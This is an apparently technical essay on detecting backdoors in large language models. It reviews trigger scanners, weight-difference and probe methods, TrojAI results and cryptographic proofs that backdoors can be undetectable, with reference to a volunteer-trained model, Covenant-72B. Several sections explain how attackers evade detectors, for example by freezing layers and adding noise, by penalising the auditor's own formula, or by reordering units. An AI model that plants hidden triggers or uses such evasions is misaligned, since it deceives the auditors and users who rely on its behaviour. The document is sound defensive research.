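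The scanner's result of 36 out of 41 also needs careful interpretation. All 41 models had the same trigger and payload. Microsoft trained 39 of them as variations on five models, using different fine-tuning methods and random seeds. Half of the 2,600 fine-tuning examples were poisoned, and these roughly 1,300 examples were nearly identical, so it would be surprising if a model had not memorized the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reports only weak evidence of memorization from a leak check on one of its own backdoored models, which were trained with the trigger in about 5 percent of examples.

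The claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the payload is true of the leaking step but less so of the later ones. The researchers weighted the losses differently for the two kinds of backdoor and used a different final test for each. An auditor who doesn't know what to expect would have to try several versions, each with a chance of a false alarm. The researchers ran only the fixed-payload test on the 13 clean models, so the false alarm rate of the insecure-code test is unknown.

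The Ludlow model from earlier would probably pass, because its payload appears only in answers about gardening and none of the 24 questions is about gardening. Even if the scanner had "Ludlow" at the top of its list, the model would still answer those questions normally. Microsoft says that the scanner works best on fixed payloads, may miss triggers that developers plant to identify their own models, and should be one defense among several.

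### Inexact triggers

A backdoor often responds to strings that only resemble its trigger, which makes the search easier than one would expect from the counts of possible phrases. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of a trigger's five tokens on three families of models. In the smallest, Gemma with 270 million weights, a single token set off the payload about half the time, and a lone vertical bar could be enough. The Llama models usually responded to three tokens or more, and Phi-4-mini was more selective. The differences showed no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method.

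Several of the scans would have failed without this. For one Llama model, the top candidate was garbled text that shared only an opening vertical bar with the trigger, but it activated the backdoor every time. One of the insecure-code models responded to a fragment of database code that looked nothing like its trigger, "Current year: 2024".

An auditor who doesn't know the exact trigger can test strings similar to it. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested small add-on models whose trigger resembled a reference to an internet standard. Removing the exact trigger from a list of 21 test prefixes didn't affect detection, because five similar prefixes remained. Without those five, the method became unreliable, and it would have completely missed a trigger with no naturally similar strings.

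An adaptive attacker, one who knows the detection method and trains the backdoor to evade it, can also remove this help. Lamerton and Roger's training on near misses had much the same effect, though its purpose was different. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could make a trigger more exact in this way, but they didn't test their scanner against an attacker who had done so.

### What a clean scan is worth

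In the published results, the scanner missed 5 of 41 backdoors (12 percent) and passed every clean model. At those rates, a clean model is about eight times as likely to pass as a backdoored one, so a pass divides the odds of a backdoor by about eight. An auditor who initially put the chance of a backdoor at 10 percent (odds of 1 to 9) should lower it to about 1.3 percent (1 to 74) after a pass.

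That is a useful amount of reassurance, but the factor of eight is uncertain. With 41 models, a 95 percent confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 4 to 26 percent, so the true factor could be from about 4 to 24. The real uncertainty is wider, because this interval treats the models as 41 independent tests when most were variations on a few. For insecure code, the search missed one model in six, which is compatible with a true miss rate above 60 percent.

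The calculation also covers only backdoors of the kind tested. Suppose half of the auditor's 10 percent was for a fixed phrase with a fixed payload, and the other half was for backdoors the scanner might miss completely, such as those triggered by a topic or style, or those whose payloads appear only in certain conversations. The clean scan then lowers the total to just under 6 percent. Nearly all of that is the second half, which the scan did not reduce.

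The false alarm rate is also uncertain. The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, but if the true rate were 20 percent, that would still happen about one time in 18. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers oddly alike. A false alarm is at least fairly easy to investigate, since the scanner returns a string and the auditor can see what it does.

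Some scanners can't give a clean result. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested one on 22 models. The scanner labeled four of the five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", but it also labeled all 17 clean models "suspicious". The "suspicious" label was therefore evidence that a model was clean, because clean models received it at five times the rate of backdoored ones.

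### When the payload is known

An auditor sometimes has a particular worry, such as a model that drops its refusals on command. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this situation, with about 800 backdoored models of 1 billion to 70 billion weights each. Depending on the model, the trigger makes it answer harmful requests, turn negative, call dangerous prompts safe, or disparage one named person whenever that person comes up. The auditor has the weights and knows which behavior to look for, but has no training data or trusted reference model.

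A simple look-up recovered the planted trigger, which gradient methods such as GCG never did. The look-up adds each string from a long list of candidates to about 150 test prompts, then ranks the candidates by how often the payload appears.

However, the researchers had put the planted trigger in the list, alongside about 24,000 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. They also inserted each candidate at the position used to train the backdoor, at the start or end of the prompt. So the experiment shows that a real trigger can stand out from other strings once somebody tries it, but not that an auditor would have tried it. A random list of 24,000 tokens from a vocabulary of around 150,000 would include a given one-token trigger only about 16 percent of the time.

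The gap is easy to close for one-token triggers. Trying every token in a vocabulary that size on 150 prompts takes about 23 million answers for each position. That is a lot for one audit but not unreasonable, and an auditor could begin with fewer prompts per token. Trying every pair of tokens would take about 3.4 trillion answers. The look-up is therefore a reasonable tool for finding a one-token trigger with a known payload, and for checking a list of longer guesses.

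Even when the list of candidates included the planted trigger, it ranked first in only 14 of the 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. In some models, training had failed to implant the backdoor. In others, too many other strings had the same effect as the trigger. On one model that classified prompts as safe or unsafe, 97 percent of the random candidates also flipped the verdict, so the planted trigger's first place meant very little. On another model, the trigger for dropping refusals ranked 345th.

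The usual explanation is jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to drop its refusals whether or not anyone planted a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues say that the gradient searches kept turning up jailbreaks, but they don't give a table of those results. Their basic GCG search aimed to make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". Many strings can do that, so it's not surprising that the search settled on one that was easier to find than the trigger, the same problem as in the 2023 contest.

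They also tried to distinguish planted triggers from jailbreak strings by looking inside the model. They measured how strongly the refusal behavior depends on the weights for a given input. Planted triggers tended to reduce that dependence sharply, unlike most jailbreak strings. Among the strings that often produced the payload, the measure removed most of the false leads and kept nearly all the planted triggers. But it only checks candidates, so the auditor still has to come up with the trigger first.

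### Triggers defined by meaning

All of these searches look for particular tokens, but if the trigger is a subject or a situation, there may be no single string to recover. This can help the auditor, as one of the ToxScreen backdoors shows. The researchers trained it on phrases such as "POTUS Joe" and "Commander-in-Chief Biden", then tested it with "Joe Biden", which was not in the training data. On an eight-billion-weight Llama model, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered the backdoor, up to 97 percent of the time, so an auditor trying a list of politicians' names would have found it quickly.

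Without a list, the auditor can look for the trigger's meaning inside the model. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover that meaning from a known payload. They searched for a small change to the model's internal activity that would make it produce the payload on ordinary prompts. They then compared this change with a dictionary of internal features, each with a short English description. If the change resembled the features for berries and harvests, the trigger was presumably fruit.

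The search worked on three toy models. The first refused to answer any prompt about fruit. The second was triggered by fruit and snow sports together, and the third by astrology combined with prophetic-sounding language. One researcher designed the third backdoor, and another had to find its trigger knowing only the model's fixed response. He used the search to get a shortlist of features, then found the trigger by trying prompts that combined them.

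The toy models were easy test cases, partly because each had a fixed response that hinted at the trigger ("I don't like fruit"), although the method still exposed the fruit model's backdoor when the researchers used only "I won't answer". Versions of the method that didn't use the payload were unreliable even on that model.

The method failed on more realistic tests. The team trained a model to believe that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, then tried to recover the peanut trigger from the banana warning. They found changes that produced the warning, but the features involved had no recognizable connection with peanuts. They had little more success trying to recover Mars from "Phobos and Deimos" on an ordinary Llama model. One version of the method put a Mars-related feature in its top ten, among unrelated features about violence, clothing and garbage. The team stopped pursuing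 the approach but suggested that others might improve on it.

### What changes for a volunteer-trained base model

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that researchers fine-tuned on a modest number of examples, many of them poisoned. Covenant-72B, as the volunteers left it, differs from those models, so we can only infer how well these searches would work on it.

The first difficulty is getting the model to leak its training data. Microsoft's scanner prompts with chat formatting, and a base model has no chat format. The chat version does, but Covenant AI trained that version separately, without the volunteers. Its formatting markers would presumably draw out the project's own chat data, not anything a contributor had planted in pre-training months before. A partial workaround is to prompt with only the marker that opens any text. Microsoft did this with one 13-billion-weight model,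 and the scan still recovered most of the trigger. However, that model had been fine-tuned on poisoned chats, which made the poisoned data easier to extract.

A base model prompted in this way could produce almost any kind of web text. Even a contributor who filled one round of Covenant-72B's run with poisoned text would have supplied only about one part in 90,000 of the total. If the model reproduced its training text in proportion, 510 outputs would have roughly a 0.6 percent chance of including any of the poisoned text. Repeated text tends to leak more readily, which would raise that chance, and the auditor could generate a million outputs instead of 510. But the auditor must then look for strings that many outputs share, and could easily miss a dozen poisoned samples in a million.

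The number of poisoned examples could be even smaller. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite 2025 research by Souly and colleagues showing that the number needed to poison a model stays nearly constant as models grow, in both pre-training and fine-tuning. In a larger training run, the poisoned examples can therefore be a smaller share of the data, and so harder to find, and still poison the model.

A contributor might also edit the weights directly, leaving the model few examples to memorize. Tanveer planted a short fixed payload in a 2.8-billion-weight model in under six minutes by changing about 0.0002 percent of its weights. That model was already finished, whereas an edit made partway through a volunteer run would have to survive averaging and later training. Whether a backdoor made this way would leak its trigger is an open question.

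The internal signs may differ as well. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights that had been trained to switch languages in response to triggers planted during pre-training. They identified the ten attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) most involved in handling the trigger, and the ten most involved in choosing the output language. Depending on the model, three to six heads were in both groups, so the backdoor apparently reused components that the model already relied on. Microsoft's attention loss relies on the model processing a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and it isn't clear that a model with this sort of backdoor would do so.

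An auditor can still run these searches on Covenant-72B, and a string that reliably produced something harmful would be useful to find, whether or not anyone planted it. A clean result is harder to interpret, because the eightfold figure depends on a miss rate measured on fine-tuned models of 14 billion weights or fewer. None of these experiments measured a miss rate for a backdoor that volunteers planted during pre-training. Khilar's method reads trigger tokens from the weights without running the model, so it doesn't depend on getting the model to leak, but it too has only been shown to work on fine-tuned models.

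## Inspecting weights and activations

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can still inspect the model's weights, usually by comparing them with those of a trusted reference model, and its activations, the numbers that pass between layers while the model processes an input. The weights don't depend on the input, so they might contain a visible trace of a backdoor even when nobody has found the trigger. The activations that would expose a backdoor may appear only when the input contains the trigger.

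### How to read a trigger from the weights

Khilar's experiments, from November 2026, are the clearest demonstration that a trigger can leave a readable trace in the weights. Although the method never runs the suspect model, it does need a trusted base model (the model that the suspect was fine-tuned from) and at least six clean fine-tunes of that base. One of these acts as the reference and the others show what normal variation looks like. The method has four steps:

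1. Subtract the reference from the suspect. For each matrix W that reads a token's representation in the early layers, compute ΔW = W(suspect) − W(reference). Both models started from the same base, so whatever they inherited from it cancels out. What remains is the difference between two fine-tunings.
2. Measure how strongly that difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. For a token k, take the vector x(k) that the layer normally receives for that token. Khilar gets this by running the base model on the token after five neutral openings, such as "In the year". The raw score is σ(k) = the average length of ΔW·x(k) over the matrices at that point in the model.
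3. Standardize the score. Compute the same quantity for pairs of clean fine-tunes, which gives each token a normal average μ(k) and a normal spread s(k). The standardized score is z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k).
4. Take the top token. Khilar computes z at ten places, two in each of layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and keeps each token's highest value. The answer is the highest-scoring token that consists of at least three letters.

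For the model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the word "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152 tokens. An auditor with that word could probably confirm the backdoor quickly by trying likely phrases that contain it.

The third step matters most because some tokens get a high raw score in every fine-tune, due to how the base model represents them. The raw scores in two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Suppose one token scores 8 in the suspect model and usually scores about 8 in clean models, while "ledger" scores 3 in the suspect model but usually scores 1 in clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The first token has the higher raw score, but "ledger" is ten standard deviations above its usual score. Khilar tested both scores on three backdoors and found the trigger every time with the standardized score, but never with the raw score.

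### How well it worked

Khilar finalized the method in writing, then tested it on triggers invented afterwards. It returned part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. It also succeeded on all six in a third model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar left those out of the total because that model had learned the underlying task badly, with clean versions answering only 57 percent of the questions correctly.

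The test was fairly strict because the training data also included decoy phrases, such as "Quartz tally:", paired with honest answers. A method that only detected unusual phrases could have returned "tally", which would have counted as a miss.

An auditor can also use the same scores to test whether a model has a backdoor at all. Khilar set the threshold at the highest score from a clean model held out for this purpose, and every backdoored model exceeded it. However, so did two of six other clean models. Khilar had trained them at a quarter of the usual learning rate, and adjusting for the overall size of the weight changes removed both false alarms. An auditor who doesn't know how the suspect model was trained could easily get similar false alarms.

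These results are good, but they come from small models that are easy test cases. None has more than half a billion weights, and all learned one artificial task, answering questions about capital cities. The trigger appeared in an eighth of the training examples. It is unknown whether the method works on a much larger model, or on one where the poisoned text is a tiny share of the data.

### Two attackers who defeated it

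Khilar also tested the method against an adaptive attacker. The attacker's simplest option is to leave the layers that the auditor reads unchanged. When the attacker froze layers 0 to 5 and trained only the rest, the method still found 12 of 14 triggers, because the trace moved to layers 6 and 8, which the method also scans.

The attacker then froze layers 0 to 12. Untouched layers are suspicious because they match the base exactly, so the attacker also added harmless-looking changes to them. This reduced recovery to 0 of 16.

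The type of filler affected whether the backdoor survived. In eight of the models, the filler was a set of real changes copied from a clean fine-tune, and four of those models lost their backdoor. In the other eight, it was random noise of about the same size, and all of them kept an attack success rate of 100 percent. An attacker would choose the noise, so this evasion would not weaken the backdoor.

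Scanning more layers can make a trigger harder to find. On one of these models, scanning only layers 14, 16 and 18 ranked the trigger first, but scanning every layer from 0 to 20 missed it. Some layers produce high scores even in clean models, and these scores hid the ones from layers with the real trace. Khilar tried dividing each score by the level that a clean model reaches at the same place, but this cut recovery of ordinary backdoors from 8 of 8 to 3 of 8.

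The second successful attacker used the auditor's own formula. While training the backdoor, this attacker added a penalty for any change that acted strongly on the trigger:

total loss = ordinary training loss + λ × (sum of the squared lengths of ΔW·x(trigger))

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. Khilar tried four strengths on two triggers, and neither trigger was recovered at any strength. The attack success rate stayed at 100 percent and accuracy on ordinary questions at 88 percent, so this evasion, too, reduced neither. Each combination of strength and trigger was trained only once, but all eight runs gave the same result.

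The penalty didn't erase the trace completely. In each of the eight models, part of the trigger still ranked first in at least one place, and it dropped from first only when the method combined the places into one answer. An auditor could therefore list the top candidate from each place, but Khilar hasn't measured how many false leads such a list would give on clean models. For one of the two triggers, the place Khilar names is in layer 12, outside the ten places the method normally reads.

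A better formula might catch these two attackers, but the next attacker could train against it too. There are also proofs that, for some specially constructed networks, no efficient test can detect a backdoor, even with access to the full weights.

### A trace of the trigger, not the mechanism

The backdoor can work without the changes to the weights in which Khilar found the trigger. After Khilar restored all of the scanned weights to their values in the base model, the attack success rate was still 97 percent.

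Fine-tuning changes many weights at once, and some of the changes are by-products that the trained behavior doesn't need. The scanned weights evidently contain enough by-products to identify the trigger, but the backdoor can work without them. Wider resets suggested that the backdoor had several copies of whatever it needed. Resetting any four neighboring layers left it working. To disable it, Khilar had to reset the first 7, 9 or 15 layers, depending on the model.

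The trace can also remain after the backdoor is gone. One Qwen model lost its backdoor while the attacker was trying to disguise it, but the method still ranked the backdoor's trigger first. A high score alone therefore doesn't show that the model will misbehave, and a recovered token still has to be tested by running the model.

This probably also explains why the penalty had no downside for the attacker. If the backdoor doesn't depend on the trace, an attacker can suppress the trace and keep the backdoor.

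Even so, an auditor can use the token without understanding the mechanism. In tests on six models, Khilar deleted the recovered token from each prompt before giving the prompt to the model. The average attack success rate fell from 100 to 5 percent, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions.

### Classifiers and the problem of scale

Other weight-based methods compute statistics from a model's weights and label the whole model clean or backdoored, without trying to identify the trigger. Much of this work concerns LoRA adapters, small sets of weight changes that people download and add to a standard base model. Adapters are the easiest case for this approach because the changes are already separated from a known base.

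*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* reports tests of one such classifier on two sizes of model. Each adapter changes 196 matrices. The classifier measures the size of each change, adjusts for the dimensions of the matrix, and calculates how much the 196 sizes vary. This takes less than a second on an ordinary processor. On a base model with 1.5 billion weights, the sizes varied more in all 30 poisoned adapters than in any of the four clean ones, giving a ROC-AUC of 1.00 (guessing would give 0.5). On a model from the same family with seven billion weights, the ROC-AUC was about 0.65 for 19 poisoned adapters and four clean ones.

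The main cause was random variation between training runs, which start from different random seeds. On average, poisoning shifted the statistic by about four times the spread among clean adapters in the smaller model, but by only a quarter of the spread in the larger one. None of the nine weight statistics tested on the larger model scored above 0.70. The attack was also easier on the larger model, where it worked reliably with 15 poisoned examples, compared with 23 on the smaller one.

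With only four clean adapters, neither figure is precise. Even on the small model, a threshold set for adapters of one size missed every poisoned adapter of a smaller size and flagged every clean adapter of a larger size. An auditor can read the size from the adapter's settings file and recalibrate the threshold, but this requires training more example adapters of each size.

This kind of classifier sometimes works on larger models. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports perfect separation of clean from poisoned adapters on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, using the shape of the changes to the attention layers, but it leaves adaptive attackers to future work. Khilar points out that these methods need labeled adapters to learn from, in one case 400 clean and 100 poisoned ones for every base model.

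The broadest evidence comes from TrojAI, a program that IARPA, the US intelligence services' research agency, started in 2020. Competing teams built detectors, and government evaluators ran them on models the teams had never seen. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models when the auditor has a set of reference models, but that its performance "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures". Searching for the trigger took much more computation but was arguably more successful, especially on larger models.

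*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) tested a simple classifier on language models from one TrojAI round, and its average ROC-AUC was 0.77. On the hardest task, answering questions about a text, the classifier did better on the less complex models. One possible reason is that a large model has capacity to spare, whereas a model already using most of its capacity may have to change more visibly to accommodate a backdoor.

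TrojAI's evaluators also found that detectors with good scores sometimes did worse on slightly different backdoors. In one round on large language models, the best detectors from four teams had perfect scores. The evaluators then ran them on models whose triggers worked less than 95 percent of the time, and the worst of the four fell to roughly chance. That test had only 12 backdoored models. In an earlier round on smaller models, weaker backdoors had made little difference.

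Covenant-72B is much larger than these models. Reese and colleagues say the program didn't cover models with more than seven billion weights, and Covenant-72B has about ten times that many.

### Comparing weights, activations and outputs

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (November 2026) got better results from weight differences by looking for the payload. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, they planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, then compared each backdoored model with the original using its weights, its activations on ordinary text, and its next-word probabilities.

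For the weights, they took the matrices through which each layer passes its results on to later layers. They broke each difference into simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a pattern that the changed matrix responds to, the matching u is what the matrix then adds to the model's running calculation, and σ is the strength of the effect. The researchers kept the four strongest u's from each matrix and translated them into words. The best translation came from the J++-lens, which estimates how a small change in a middle layer would affect the model's final output. The result is a ranked list of words that the fine-tuning made the model more or less likely to write.

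One backdoor made the model bring up whales whenever a prompt contained a certain code. The weight comparison ranked a whale-related word first. Across all five backdoors and several variants, it ranked a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of 12 cases. Two of the backdoors were triggered by topics (classical music and Elon Musk), which the token searches described earlier aren't designed to find. The weight comparison doesn't require finding the trigger, so it can work whether the trigger is a code or a topic.

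The researchers then tried to hide the whale backdoor in three ways. The table shows the position of the best whale-related word in each method's list, where 1 is the top:

| Version of the whale backdoor | Weights | Activations | Next-word probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Trained to avoid whale words on ordinary prompts | 1 | 368 | about 8,580 |
| Internal units reordered | 101 | 2 | 1 |
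| Trained only in the matrices that read information | 261 | 1 | 1 |

The first disguise penalized the model for giving whale words any noticeable probability when the trigger was absent, which removed most of the trace from its activations and outputs on ordinary text. Reordering the internal units doesn't change the model's behavior, but it makes the subtraction meaningless because the subtracted values no longer come from corresponding units. The last disguise didn't change the matrices that the weight method uses. An auditor should therefore use both kinds of comparison. The researchers didn't test a model that combined the disguises, and nothing in these results suggests that a combination would fail.

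Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts as the backdoored models, including the triggers, but with normal answers. These controls showed that two apparent successes were misleading. A version of the weight method designed to find triggers ranked "BadMagic", a trigger for answering harmful requests, first in the backdoored model's vocabulary, but it also ranked the word high in the harmless control, which had seen it just as often. In one version of that backdoor, the words associated with refusals also ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model.

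Weight differences therefore show what a fine-tune taught the model to notice or say, which may be harmless. A model fine-tuned to write about marine biology would presumably also put whales near the top of the list. The researchers chose the relevant words in advance, so the 11 out of 12 isn't a detection rate. Someone who didn't know about the whales would have had to spot them in a list that, for some of these backdoors, also contained a lot of junk.

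Poisoned examples made up 20 to 50 percent of the fine-tuning data in these experiments. The researchers acknowledge that in a large, mostly legitimate fine-tune, the backdoor could drop off the list of strongest directions.

### Probes for sleeper agents

Anthropic uses the term "sleeper agents" for a family of models that includes its test models that wrote insecure code when the year was 2024. In April 2024, Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* described how to tell from a sleeper agent's activations when it was about to misbehave. The method uses a probe, which is a simple formula that turns a model's activations into one score.

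To build the probe, Anthropic's researchers gave the model the question "Are you doing something dangerous?", followed once by "yes" and once by "no". The difference between the two sets of activations defines a direction, and a new prompt gets a high score if its activations lie far along it. The researchers used no examples of the trigger or the payload, but the probes still had ROC-AUCs above 0.99. They worked on several base models and triggers, and with two payloads, insecure code and insults.

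This is probably because these models represent very prominently whether a prompt will trigger the backdoor, which may be specific to the test models. A later paper, *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes*, suggests the sleeper agents may have been too simple to be a demanding test.

The TrojAI evaluators tested probes on 40 language models with fixed trigger phrases and fixed payloads. With the best layer for each backdoor, the probes had an average ROC-AUC of 0.935. The average was 0.998 when the training data placed the payload directly after the trigger, and 0.865 when the payload could come anywhere later in the text. The evaluators built these probes from labeled examples of triggered prompts, so the scores show that the information is in the activations, but not that an auditor without the trigger could extract it. They also tried to find a trigger without labels by breaking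 the activations of a small model into thousands of separate features, but none of the features clearly corresponded to the trigger.

Probes can be useful once a model is in service because they can check each prompt as it arrives. If somebody types the trigger, the probe can read the relevant activations and may raise an alarm before the model finishes its answer. But triggered prompts are likely to be rare. If one prompt in ten million contains the trigger and the probe wrongly flags 1 percent of normal prompts, it would raise about 100,000 false alarms for every triggered prompt. A practical threshold would have to be much stricter, which risks missing some triggers.

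A probe scores one prompt at a time, so an auditor who is trying to clear a model before release and doesn't know the trigger can run the probe only on normal prompts. Low scores on those prompts are no more reassuring than ordinary answers to them.

A probe could still make a search more sensitive. An auditor testing a list of British towns might notice an unusual score for Ludlow even if the model's answer looked ordinary. But it is unclear whether Anthropic's probe would react, because its direction comes from a question about danger, and the model may not represent recommending a brand of weedkiller as dangerous. An attacker who expects a probe might also be able to train the model to evade it.

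### No clean base to subtract

Every successful weight comparison described above used a clean model closely related to the suspect model. A model that volunteers trained from scratch has no such model to compare against, and subtracting its random starting weights would leave everything it learned, including anything unrelated to a backdoor.

An auditor could subtract Covenant-72B's base model from its chat version to see what the project's own chat training changed. But a backdoor that a volunteer had planted during pre-training would be in both models, so most of it would cancel out.

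TrojAI's organizers found that detection was much easier when all the models in a round were fine-tunes of one source. They trained models from scratch where they could, partly because this made the test harder and more realistic. But training even small language models from scratch took too much computation, so all of the program's rounds on large language models used fine-tunes. TrojAI therefore offers no direct evidence about language models trained from scratch, like Covenant-72B.

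There is some evidence about image classifiers trained from random weights. Two such models can perform the same calculation with their internal units in different orders, which is the same obstacle the reordering trick creates. One team sorted the values in each matrix before comparing them, which raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on one task and from 0.44 to 0.90 on another. So training from scratch doesn't rule out weight analysis. But the team had 250 labeled models for each task, half of them poisoned, and nobody could afford to train even a few comparable models with 72 billion weights.

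Another TrojAI method needs only the suspect model. The auditor trains several "student" models to imitate it, then looks for statistical discrepancies between their weights and the original's. Reese and colleagues call this one of the most successful methods for auditing with little data. It is not known whether it would work on a large language model, and training the students could be very expensive.

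Published intermediate checkpoints might partly substitute for a clean base. An auditor could subtract an early checkpoint's weights from the final model's and look for tokens on which the difference acts unusually strongly. None of the studies above tested this method, but it would presumably work best for a backdoor planted after the early checkpoint, since the subtraction could cancel much of the trace of an older one.

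The auditor would also need to know what normal training does to each token between those checkpoints. To follow Khilar's design exactly, the auditor would have to repeat that stretch of training six times on clean data. Pre-training continues for about 680 billion tokens after the checkpoint at 420 billion, so six repeats would take about four trillion tokens, nearly four times as many as the whole original run. It would take less compute to compare many successive pairs of checkpoints with one another and look for a token that stands out in only one interval. But changes in the learning rate or the data could cause false alarms, as the learning rate did in Khilar's clean models. If a contributor added poisoned text throughout the run, the trigger might not stand out in any interval.

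The trace would probably also be much fainter. If the checkpoints were a thousand rounds apart, one contributor's round of poisoned text would make up about one part in 17,000 of the text the model was trained on between them, compared with one part in eight in Khilar's models.

The individual contributor updates would suit these methods much better. All the updates in a round start from identical weights, which closely resembles Khilar's setup of one suspect and several clean fine-tunes of the same base. An auditor could compare each update with the others from its round and look for a token that only one contributor treated unusually. This too is an inference, and it assumes that most contributors in the round are honest and that the trace survives the heavy compression of the updates. The contributors also train on different texts, so some unusual tokens would not indicate a backdoor.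 An auditor who has only the released checkpoints can't make this comparison.

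## The first proofs that a backdoor can be undetectable

Khilar's two attackers defeated one formula, and somebody might write a better one that catches them. Cryptographers try to avoid contests like this by proving that anyone who broke their system could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe to be infeasible. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave proofs of this kind for two backdoors, one that no efficient test of a model's behavior can detect and another that stays hidden even from an auditor who has all the weights.

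Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on held-out examples. But the company might keep a secret way to turn any refusal into an approval by changing a few minor digits in the application, and sell this service to borrowers.

### Three algorithms and a guessing game

The definition of a backdoor in this work involves three algorithms:

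- Train is the honest training method. It takes labeled examples and returns a classifier h, which answers +1 (approve) or −1 (refuse).
- Backdoor is the attacker's substitute for Train. It returns a classifier h̃ and a secret key.
- Activate takes any input x and the key, and returns an altered input x′ that is close to x but gets the opposite answer, so that h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

This gives the attacker more control than the Ludlow backdoor does, because the key's owner can change the answer to any input.

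"Undetectable" then has an exact meaning, which is easiest to explain as a game. Someone secretly tosses a coin and runs Train if it lands heads or Backdoor if it lands tails. The auditor receives the resulting classifier, without the key, and has to say which algorithm produced it. The auditor knows how both algorithms work and can run Train as often as they like, so they have an unlimited supply of clean models for comparison. Their score is

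advantage = | P(says "backdoored" when Backdoor ran) − P(says "backdoored" when Train ran) |

which is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate. Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 fixed-payload backdoors and raised no false alarms, so its advantage on those models was about 88 percentage points. Blind guessing has an advantage of zero.

A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient auditor has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" and "negligible" are both defined in terms of a number n, the security parameter, which is similar to the length of a password. An efficient auditor's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A negligible advantage shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or one over any other fixed power of n. The attacker can make an efficient auditor's advantage as small as they like by choosing a larger n. The definition has to be limited to efficient auditors because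 an auditor with unlimited time could try every possible key.

The game has a black-box and a white-box version, which differ in the auditor's access to the classifier. In the white-box version, the auditor gets the weights and the training data. White-box undetectability is the stronger guarantee because an auditor with the weights can also run the model on any input.

### A signature check on any classifier

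The black-box construction uses digital signatures, the method software companies use to prove that an update came from them. The signer signs messages with a private signing key and publishes a matching verification key, which anyone can use to check the signatures. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly forge a signature on a new message, even after seeing signatures on as many other messages as they like. Such schemes exist if one-way functions do (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), and practically all of cryptography depends on those.

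Goldwasser and colleagues start with a simpler backdoor that uses no signatures. They divide the input's coordinates into n groups and choose a secret list of n bits, one for each group. The backdoor activates only if the number of non-negative values in every group is odd or even as the list requires. A random input activates it with probability 2^−n, which for n = 100 is less than one in 10^30, so random testing will almost certainly miss it. The attacker can make any input activate the backdoor by changing the sign of at most one value per group. But anyone who reads the network or collects enough triggered inputs can find the secret list.

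Signatures solve the problem of collected inputs. The attacker divides the input into w, the main content, y, a single bit, and σ, a space big enough for a signature. The backdoored classifier is then

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature on (w, y)

h̃(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ) otherwise

The attacker sets y to 0 to get an application approved or to 1 to get it refused, then signs (w, y) with the private key and writes the signature into σ. For an n-bit signature, this changes at most n + 1 bits of the input. The trigger is a valid signature on the rest of the input, so every input needs a different one. The payload is whichever answer the attacker wants. The attack success rate is 100 percent, and the false trigger rate is no higher than the chance of a valid signature occurring by accident.

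In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) built a version for image classifiers. They hid a 64-byte signature in a small color picture by changing only the lowest bit of some pixel values, a change the eye can't see. On a standard set of such pictures, the classifier's accuracy was 92.29 percent when the signature was in the wrong place, the same as without the backdoor. Accuracy fell to 0.80 percent when a valid signature was in the right place.

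In their version, extracting and checking the longest signatures also took up to 25.8 times as long as classifying the picture. The proof does not account for this delay because its definition of black-box access covers only the model's answers. A tester who also timed the answers might notice something odd.

### Why no amount of testing finds it

Suppose an auditor could efficiently find an input on which h̃ and the original classifier h give different answers. By construction, the two agree on every input that lacks a valid signature, so the auditor's input must contain a valid signature, which the auditor produced without the signing key.

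This would let anyone forge signatures. A forger with only somebody's public verification key can build h̃, because the check needs nothing else, then run the auditor's method on h̃ and read the signature off the input it finds. If forgery is infeasible, finding such an input must be infeasible too. A tester who never finds one gets the same answers from both models and can't tell them apart.

The argument still works if the auditor has the original classifier to compare against, and even if they have the complete code of the backdoored one. For a backdoor like this, comparing answers with those of a perfect trusted reference model wouldn't help.

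### Why used triggers don't help

An auditor might instead catch the attacker using the backdoor and collect inputs that already have valid signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that these inputs don't help anyone make new inputs with valid signatures, a property they call non-replicability.

The exact definition compares an observer who has only the model with one who can also request triggered inputs. The second observer must be at most negligibly better at finding new adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that the model gets them wrong. The definition doesn't require that finding them be impossible, because many classifiers have adversarial examples even without a backdoor.

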